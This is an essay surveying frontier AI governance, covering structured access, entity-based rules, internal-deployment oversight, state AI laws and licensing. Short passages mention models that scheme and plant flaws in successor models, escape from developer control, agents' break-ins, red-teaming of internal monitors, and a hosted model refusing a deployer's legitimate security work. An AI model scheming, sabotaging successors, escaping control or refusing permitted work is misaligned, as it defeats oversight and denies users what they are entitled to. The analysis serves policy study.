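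### What providers can already enforce

Rules about access depend on technical tools, most of which are already commercially available. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways to govern a model while it is running, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider had the underlying technology in commercial use.

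These include all seven of the tools that Ansari classes as enforcement, such as permissions for each customer, filters on the model's output, limits on where it runs and a switch to suspend it. Providers often built them for billing or to share out capacity. Anthropic, for instance, allowed accounts on its lowest usage tier 50 requests a minute and those on its highest 4,000. A regulator could use the same kind of limit to restrict how much anyone uses a dangerous capability. Providers also keep logs for later investigation. By default, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google kept its for 90.

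Most of the five remaining tools would let an outsider check on the provider. Ansari expects it will be two or three years before providers can routinely prove that a model ran inside a sealed part of a chip. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer need more research, as do certificates attached to each answer. So providers can already watch their customers quite closely, but a regulator who wants to know what a provider is running still largely has to trust the provider's reports. Ansari also stresses that a tool already on sale can still fail against a capable opponent.

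### The head start

Companies argue that if defenders who maintain important software get early access to a strong model, they can find and repair flaws in it before attackers have a tool good enough to find them. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it wrote that skills like those of Mythos would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. OpenAI speaks of a "narrowing window" for defenders, and Google of a "critical head start".

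Whether this works depends on two lengths of time. Suppose defenders get a model eight weeks before the public and need six weeks to find a flaw, write a patch and install it everywhere. They finish two weeks before attackers can start looking, so the head start protects them. If the same work takes twenty weeks, attackers have the model for twelve weeks while the flaw is still open. In general:

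weeks of exposure = weeks needed to patch − weeks of head start (or zero, if the result is negative)

With Carbon's thirteen days, a defender who needed six weeks would have been exposed for about four.

The formula covers a single flaw, but most organisations have many to fix. A team that needs twenty weeks to fix all of its flaws at a steady pace will have fixed 40% of them after eight weeks, and it can start with the worst. So even a head start that is too short to fix everything helps. But the formula overstates the case for controlling access in one respect, because the head start ends when the first attacker gets a comparable model from any source. A company can control when it releases its own model, but not when a rival releases one or when an open-weight model catches up.

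Patching flaws seems to take longer than finding them. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about eight weeks. Around the same time, users of Anthropic's separate product Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop, a news site on computer security. At that pace, patching 10,000 would take about fourteen weeks, though this is a rough estimate because the flaws and organisations were different. CyberScoop also cites a joint report by three security organisations, which warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

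The choice of early partners matters because a head start helps most when it goes to organisations that can patch quickly and whose software many other people use. The head start ends once the patches are in place, so it doesn't justify restricting a model permanently. A permanent tier such as Red Team Access needs a different justification, namely that the ability to write exploits will remain too dangerous to offer to unvetted users.

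### Who gets chosen

Selection on these grounds tends to favour organisations that are already large. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Two of the original Glasswing partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and a smaller security company without the model would have had to compete against them. Google tells organisations that want to join Fairwind to contact their Google Cloud account team, which is easier for those that are already customers.

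Defenders of the programmes reply first that the benefits reach people outside them. Anthropic says its partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers worldwide can target. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people outside Glasswing. This is a good argument about security, but it does not answer the commercial complaint, because a security company that learns to use the strongest model six months before its rivals keeps that advantage after the patches are released.

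Their second reply is that companies can subsidise those who would otherwise miss out. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing's participants and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a further $35 million in credits for organisations that help the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. Most of this help is credit for Anthropic's own product, so it also brings in users. The published criteria have helped smaller applicants too, since a little-known testing firm can now qualify with certificates and a client reference.

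In 2022, Shevlane answered critics' broader objection that structured access would concentrate power in the hands of developers. He doubted that publishing models would spread power. Open release lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. People who already have authority or money may also gain the most from it. He points out that if everyone could get handcuffs, the police would still benefit most, because the law permits them to make arrests. Similarly, employees cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

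That casts doubt on the alternative, but it does not show that a company should choose its own users. Shevlane suggested that governments or civil society groups could set the access rules instead, or that a shared platform could host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use them. Toh and Jain accept that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands, and rely on a broad middle tier and access for independent researchers to limit the damage. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for this kind of security work in the medium term. By December the company was still approving applicants itself, with the US government taking part only in the highest tier.

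## The case for governing the organisation

Access programmes control a provider's customers but leave the provider itself free to train a more dangerous model, guard it badly, or let its own staff use it without restrictions. Advocates of governing the organisation want the law to cover these decisions, whatever model the company is working on.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) call this approach entity-based regulation. They contrast it with model-based regulation, which applies to any model with a certain property, and use-based regulation, which applies to particular uses of AI such as hiring or lending. They would keep some rules of both kinds but give them a smaller role. Their proposal applies only to frontier AI companies.

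### The model below the threshold

The best-known American attempt at model-based regulation was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The governor vetoed it in September.

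In the same month, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. It was much better than its rivals at mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at both, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The threshold would therefore have missed a model that regulators had reason to examine, because coding skill matters for cyberattacks.

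It would have missed o1-mini because it counted only the operations used in training. Models like o1 also improve when they use more compute on each answer. A user who lets such a model think for an hour instead of a minute gets a more capable system, but the number of training operations stays the same.

Even the training figure is hard to define, because somebody has to decide which of a cluster's operations count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a failed stretch of training that the developer had to repeat. They also ask what happens if a regulated model produces a design that needs less compute, and the developer uses it to train a model below the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on training and another 3 × 10²⁵ on generating data for it. Only a state that counts the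 data, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, would regulate the model.

Thresholds can also cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed it would apply to five to fifteen providers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold within a few years. The European Commission could raise the threshold to single out the most advanced models again, but the same threshold could not also fall to keep covering the same capability, as Al Ramiah and colleagues want.

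Lawmakers might instead regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Such a rule would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation.

These objections apply to using compute as a legal trigger. They do not rule out withholding chips as a way to stop someone from training a large model.

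### Rules on uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of use-based regulation is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit, insurance or similar services. Small choices leading up to a decision also counted as decisions under the bill. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. A manager who asked a chatbot to help write the job description might have needed one too.

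Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, which they say HB 1709 would have exempted as a user, but the point holds for a larger employer. It is a weaker argument against use-based rules in general, because HB 1709 was very broad and they accept that assessments might be reasonable for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans.

Their other argument applies however broad the rule is. A model may learn during training to deceive people, and the business that later uses it has little chance of noticing. If the danger is that a system will blackmail or defraud its users, it makes little sense to put the legal duty on them.

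### Banks and drugs

American law regulates medicines one product at a time. This works because nothing a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory usually makes it more dangerous. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's procedures fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI companies resemble banks. Hundreds of millions of people may depend on one company's system, and the system's safety depends on how well the company watches for new attacks and responds to them.

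The comparison fits hosted models best. A company that publishes a model's weights no longer runs most of the copies, so an open-weight model is more like the drug that has left the factory.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe three failures that rules about models would not catch:

- A developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly, and a foreign adversary steals it and builds strong models of its own.
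- A developer does not vet its staff properly, and an insider sabotages the systems that keep its work safe.
- A developer quietly abolishes an internal body that was there to prevent such things.

The developer's models might be the same before and after each of these. Risks can also come from a combination of models. A company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone.

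The law would therefore need a trigger that describes the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and expect that list to change more slowly than training methods do. Legislators without technical training could also follow a company's spending more easily than its algorithms.

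They leave open what a covered company would have to do. A light law would require it to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent safety auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would require constant inspections, site licences and staff clearances, as in the nuclear industry. Under any of these laws, a company could report at regular intervals on all its systems, so no regulator would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

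### Companies below the line

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot because so few firms are at the frontier.

They have more trouble with a small firm that builds something dangerous. At the eight-month halving rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes $1 billion of compute today would take about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. Research budgets cover more than compute, and the rate may have changed, but a company could still plausibly reach today's frontier while spending far less than the trigger.

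Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "we do not have any very good answer" for systems behind the frontier. If only a few of the firms developing these systems were dangerous, a second entity-based law could cover them. If there were many, governments might have to restrict who could possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. That is a good reason to start with those companies, but rules limited to them will miss more of the risk as capabilities spread.

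### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is the clearest case for entity-based rules. If a law applies only when a company releases a model, the company can use that model for months before the law has any effect. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves, because a system that can do AI research gives its owner an advantage over competitors.

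They worry about two outcomes. A system might be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it could plant flaws in its successors if researchers used it to build them. Or the system might work as intended and give one company enormous power before anyone outside noticed.

Suppose a company has just trained a model that can do much of its researchers' work. Stix and colleagues propose that an internal deployment team test the model for scheming and other dangerous capabilities before staff begin to use it. If the results exceeded a limit the company had set in advance, the company would restrict the model's use. Security researchers might get full access and the sales department none. The company would log how staff used the model, cap their usage and lock the accounts of anyone who broke the rules. It might also limit how much critical code the model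 could write on its own.

The team would send its findings to an oversight board, which would decide whether the company could use the model, who could use it, and for what. Stix and colleagues would prefer outside experts to employees on this board, and think government officials might eventually join it. The board would also share test results and the rules on use with cleared staff and selected government agencies. In return, a government might offer help with energy supplies or physical security.

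All this would be voluntary. The company would set the lines and, in most versions, appoint the board. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a company may overrule or disband such a board, and cite what happened to OpenAI's earlier board.

Disclosure gives outsiders some means of checking. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what a company should report about its internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They include any model that does work shaping the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. If the full list is too much, they would start with four questions:

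- Which worrying behaviours does the company look for, and what will it do if it finds them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially useful because its answer is a number that a regulator can track over time. If the share fell from 90% to 40% between two reports, the regulator would know that AI was doing more of the work of building AI with nobody checking it. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details.

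The main weakness is that a company could understate its risks without anyone outside knowing. Charnock and colleagues think a written record discourages this, because others can hold the company to it later, but they also want outsiders to have direct access. They cite David Rein of the evaluation group METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

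### Who may decide and who can stop it

Even when a board oversees an organisation, it can be unclear who was responsible for a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose governing individual decisions, with a named person responsible for each consequential one. These include choices made before a release that make it hard to stop, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

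Before anyone acted on a decision, the company would record who had supplied the evidence, who had objected and why, who had decided, and whether it was still possible to stop. It would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary with the decision owner's name. The objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely. After a serious accident, reviewers would check whether the owner had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing, and the owner could defend a reasonable decision that had turned out badly.

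The supervisor would be an independent team inside the laboratory with the power to stop training runs above a stated amount of compute, the release of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors' salaries, and the person who can order a stop would not report to the chief executive. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this, but point out that it does not include independent pay or the power to stop anything.

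Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each laboratory to publish how long each new generation of model took to build and how long an independent team needed to complete a review whose scope was fixed in advance. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every 20 weeks and its one review team needs 30 weeks for each. The first review ends 30 weeks after its model is ready for release, the second 40 weeks after and the third 50 weeks after. By then the laboratory has built two more models. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat any ratio between the two times as safe, because a review's length does not establish its quality. They want the laboratory to state in advance which checks it must complete before it takes the next step.

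A laboratory could publish the names, times and rules now, without waiting for its competitors. The power to stop would need a contract with an outside body, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a laboratory facing an expensive stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. They conclude that a lasting arrangement needs a law. Even legal powers may go unused. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and worried about it for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The proposal as a whole is untested, and three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

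### Provider or deployer

Rosenbacke and colleagues want hospitals, banks and other deployers to keep decision records too, and to name someone who can overrule the AI system. The model's provider may disagree with that person, and Wang (2026) asks which of them should have the last word on a particular action in *Final Authority in AI Governance*.

The provider sees a new model's dangerous capabilities before anyone else and can apply the same rule to every customer. The deployer knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. When an insurer's AI agent is about to send a claimant's medical file to an outside doctor, for example, the insurer knows whether it has approved the doctor and whether the file may leave the company. The provider sees little more than a request to send a document. Wang would let the insurer decide whether to send the file, but the provider would still decide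 whether to release a model and who may use its most dangerous capabilities.

In most cases this gives each side a veto. The agent sends the file only if the provider's safeguards allow it and the insurer approves. Wang's division of authority does not settle harder cases, in which a safeguard blocks work that the deployer considers legitimate, as when Anthropic's hosted models refused to help Hugging Face read its attack logs in July 2026. Hugging Face knew why it needed the help, which is a reason to let the deployer decide. But the work also involved hacking knowledge, which providers have good reason to restrict.

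Wang has better evidence for the claim that people are being held responsible for AI systems they do not fully control. In an IBM survey that the paper cites, two-thirds of the technology executives questioned were in this position. The paper's overall comparison, which rates deployers best on five of six criteria, deserves more caution. Some of the criteria, such as working across different suppliers' software, closely match the strengths of a framework that Wang, who works for a private company, is promoting.

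### What the law requires

California's SB 53 was the first of these laws to take effect. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the EU, companies can voluntarily follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

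The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the RAISE amendment in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It takes the code's rules on internal use and incidents from Charnock and colleagues' account of them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
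|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Public, with a yearly review | Public, with a yearly review | Unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a yearly review |
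| Internal use | Risk summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Risk summary every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Description of how the company uses the model, including to develop other models |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
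| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code itself |

The two state laws combine a model trigger with a company trigger, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested as an intermediate step. Both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but neither mentions the compute used to generate synthetic data. The company trigger is based on revenue, not research spending. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would therefore have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it would not need a safety framework or be subject to the main fines.

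A large developer's framework must explain how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights, manages internal use and makes sure staff follow the rules. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company writes its own framework, and the law makes it binding. The company can change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be fined.

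Of Ball and Ramakrishnan's three failures, SB 53 does most to address the abolished safety body. A company that had described the body in its framework would have to announce the change, and the law protects safety staff who report violations. The law only partly addresses the disloyal insider. The framework must cover insiders who tamper with or take weights, but companies are not required to vet staff. The law does little about the stolen secret. Its security rules mention weights but not algorithms, and even a theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury.

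The EU code covers more of a company's internal workings. Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market, and to lighter tests throughout its development. They must tell the AI Office who in the company is responsible for each part of risk management, and check every year whether they have followed their own framework. These commitments depend on officials who can judge what companies send them. The drafting chairs wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

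The state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it.

New York has gone further than California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the RAISE Act and can write further rules. Placing the office there fits the comparison with banks. From January 2027 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. But the act gives the office no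 express power to reject a complete statement because the company seems unsafe, so the scheme is a compulsory register rather than a licence.

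## The case for licensing by the state

A developer that files the statement New York requires and pays its share of the office's costs may operate a frontier model in the state, even if officials think the model is dangerous. Under a licensing law, it would have to wait for their approval. Supporters of licensing think a company should not make a decision by itself that could endanger millions of people, even if it has good intentions and a strict internal board.

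### What a licence adds to a reporting duty

Suppose a developer tells the government on Monday that it plans to release a model, and that its tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons were inconclusive. Under a reporting law, the developer can release the model on Tuesday. Officials who object have to find a rule that the developer broke and then seek a penalty, and people may use the model for months while they do. Under a licensing law, the release is illegal until officials approve it, so the developer has to resolve the doubt first.

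A licence also gives the state continuing power over its holder. Officials can attach conditions, such as a minimum security standard, inspect the company for compliance, and withdraw the licence if it fails to comply. Losing the right to sell its main product would hurt a large developer far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, makes an early case for licensing. It describes three ways to make developers follow safety standards: voluntary certification, an authority that punishes breaches, and a licence. It reserves licences for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and other approaches look inadequate. It says that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The case for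 licensing therefore depends on the evidence of danger. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 strengthened it, though they fell far short of a catastrophe.

The history of American drug regulation shows why the details of a licensing law matter. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts how a company tested a new liquid medicine in 1937 for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse, so an overworked agency could let a bad drug through by missing the deadline. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects. A licensing law for AI would also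 have to specify what happens when the regulator does not answer in time.

### Five things the state can license

| Licence for | What officials decide | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre | Whether the site is secure enough for frontier training | What the model will be able to do |
| A training run | Whether a developer may train a particular model, and with what precautions | Abilities that nobody predicted |
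| A release | Whether customers or the public may use the finished model | Theft and internal use before the release |
| An organisation | Whether a company is fit to do frontier work at all | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| An individual | Whether a person may do a particular sensitive job | Failures that no single person controls |

A release licence most resembles the approval of a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that it would be enough alone, because an unreleased model still carries risks from theft and internal use, and a company might never release its best model and sell only the inventions the model produces. They would therefore consider licensing development too. American law already takes this approach to experimental aircraft, requiring a special certificate before anyone may test them.

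In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that licences for training runs could grow out of existing reporting duties. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run, then also submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. To enforce the licences, Belfield would let only companies that accept this oversight accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run.

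Proposals for AI less often include licences for individuals, but American law has a close precedent. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, and the government assesses whether they pose a security risk. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* offers a more familiar comparison with driving, where each rule applies to whoever controls the relevant decision. A car must meet safety standards, its driver must pass a test, and the bar that serves the driver needs a licence, which it can lose.

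### From application to appeal

Salvador proposes the most detailed approval process for AI, based on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types. The process starts well before there is a model to release and leads to a release licence.

1. A developer that plans to train a model above a large compute threshold applies for permission to begin. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
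2. While the developer trains the model under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for a legal release, and the developer proposes an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments. The regulator verifies the results and checks them against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions of release, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

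One requirement might be that the model gives a beginner no significant help in making a dangerous virus. The developer might propose that biologists and professional attackers spend four weeks trying to get such help from it. If they succeed, the developer has to improve the safeguards and repeat the experiment, or ask for a narrower licence that covers only vetted laboratories. Smith would also make developers test their models regularly during training and watch for dangerous behaviour after release.

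A developer denied a licence could challenge the decision in court. American courts strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary or capricious", so the regulator would have to give reasons, base them on evidence, and treat similar models alike. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) advise lawmakers to state clearly what a developer is entitled to and when in the process that entitlement begins, because this affects what procedure the Constitution guarantees the developer.

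The weak part of the scheme is the list of requirements. Salvador counts writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments among the main unsolved problems, along with developers who use a model internally without permission. Salvador cites aviation's record of two deaths on American commercial flights from 2010 to 2024. That period was remarkably safe, although a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, just after it ended. But aviation regulators know a great deal about why aircraft fail, whereas Smith wrote in 2024 that AI developers were still discovering new abilities and safety problems in their models after release. A licence could therefore give the public more confidence in a model than the tests justify.

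### The reactor and the people at its controls

Nuclear power shows how a state can license a facility and its staff separately. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to run a commercial reactor without a federal licence and requires licences for the people who operate the controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues both. Traditionally, a company has needed a permit to build a plant and then a licence, lasting up to 40 years, to run it.

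Under Part 55 of the commission's regulations, as it stood in 2025, a trainee operator's employer must certify that she has completed its training and that it needs her. She must also take a medical examination, a written exam, and an operating test, partly on a simulator. If she fails, she can apply again after two months. The wait rises to six months after a second refusal and two years after a third. Her licence lasts six years, covers only the plant named on it, and ends if she leaves her employer. To keep it active, she must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. She also takes an operating test every year and a written exam every two years.

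While the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed operator must be at the controls. In an emergency, the staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it and a senior operator approves.

Several of these features could carry over to AI. The state could require a developer to get separate permissions to train a model and to use it, much as a power company needs them to build and to run a plant. It could also license the few people in a company who can start a frontier training run, remove a model's safeguards, or let AI agents work outside a closed test environment. Each licence could cover only one family of models, and lapse unless its holder kept up their training. A licensed person on duty with clear authority to stop the work might have helped during OpenAI's tests in 2026.

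The comparison fails in other respects. A reactor has one control room, but millions of people give instructions to a hosted model, and an open-weight model has no central point of control, so licensing every user like a reactor operator would be absurd. Nuclear engineers understand reactors well enough to set an exam with right answers and build a simulator that behaves like the plant. Nobody could yet write an equally reliable exam on what a new model will do. Plants also change slowly, while developers replace their models every few months, so a six-year licence would soon cover knowledge of obsolete systems.

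### China's permission system

China already requires something close to a release licence. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, a provider offering a service to the public in China must pass a security assessment and register if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Registration is legally a filing, but in practice a public chatbot needs it before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It was therefore registering about 15 to 20 services a month, which counts against the claim that no state could run such a system.

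However, the system mainly checks whether a model's answers are acceptable, rather than whether the model could cause a catastrophe. Guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 told providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with violations of "core socialist values". In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The Interim Measures exempt companies and laboratories that do not offer a service to the public, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without registering it.

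Critics of licensing fear this kind of political use. Mark and Scher give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square protests by asking to change the subject. They distinguish between censoring opinions and stopping a model from giving instructions for a bioweapon. The distinction is sound, but a regulator that can reject a model for one reason may find it easy to add others. Supporters of licensing therefore need a law that limits the grounds for rejection.

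### Two American bills

The FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026, would license the inspectors of frontier developers rather than the developers. According to BillTrack50, a service that summarises legislation, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess the largest developers and judge whether each developer's safety framework does enough to reduce catastrophic risk. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to fixing technical standards in law, because the inspectors could change their methods as models change. Fathom, another supporter, stresses that the government could revoke the licence of an inspector whose work proved unreliable.

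The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk, which tracks bills for businesses, puts the penalties for disobeying an order at up to $10 million and ten years in prison. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Anthropic circulated a rival draft in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.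 No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, and would weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

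The bills differ mainly over which side must go to court. If the department learned on a Friday that a model was helping people build a bioweapon, the FRONTIER Act would let it order a suspension that day, and the company would ordinarily have to go to court to overturn it. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to prepare a case, and the model would presumably stay available until a judge ruled. The FRONTIER Act is better for a fast-moving danger, while Anthropic's draft gives more protection against an official who acts on weak evidence or out of hostility.

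They also treat evaluators differently. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the department but need no licence, and a developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim nevertheless thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

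Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, though the company has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state law. Under either bill, a developer could release a model without prior permission unless the government intervened, so neither is a full licensing law.

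### Are model weights speech?

A law that forbids a developer to publish its weights might violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent concerns Snuffle, an encryption program whose author needed an export licence to publish it freely in the 1990s. A district court held that the program's source code was speech. The Ninth Circuit also sided with the author on appeal, in a decision that is not binding, but it distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine.

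Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea to another person. Rozenshtein (2024) takes a similar view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech" because developers make them out of human expression.

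Whether a model's output counts as speech is a separate question. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that it does, and that government should not decide what a model may produce. Alexander Tsesis, a law professor, replies that models lack a human speaker's intentions and reason, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026). Mark and Scher expect courts to protect people who use a model to express themselves, without giving the model rights. The Supreme Court has not settled these questions, though Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court? (Part One)* found that in a 2024 case on social media, almost every justice showed some scepticism about treating AI tools as protected speech.

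If the First Amendment does apply, a licence is a "prior restraint", a restriction on speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher think that courts would still accept one with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify each refusal. The last safeguard is a problem for supporters of licensing, because approval schemes like Salvador's require the developer to prove that its model is safe. A court might instead require the government to prove that the model is dangerous, which would make the procedure more like Anthropic's draft than like drug approval.

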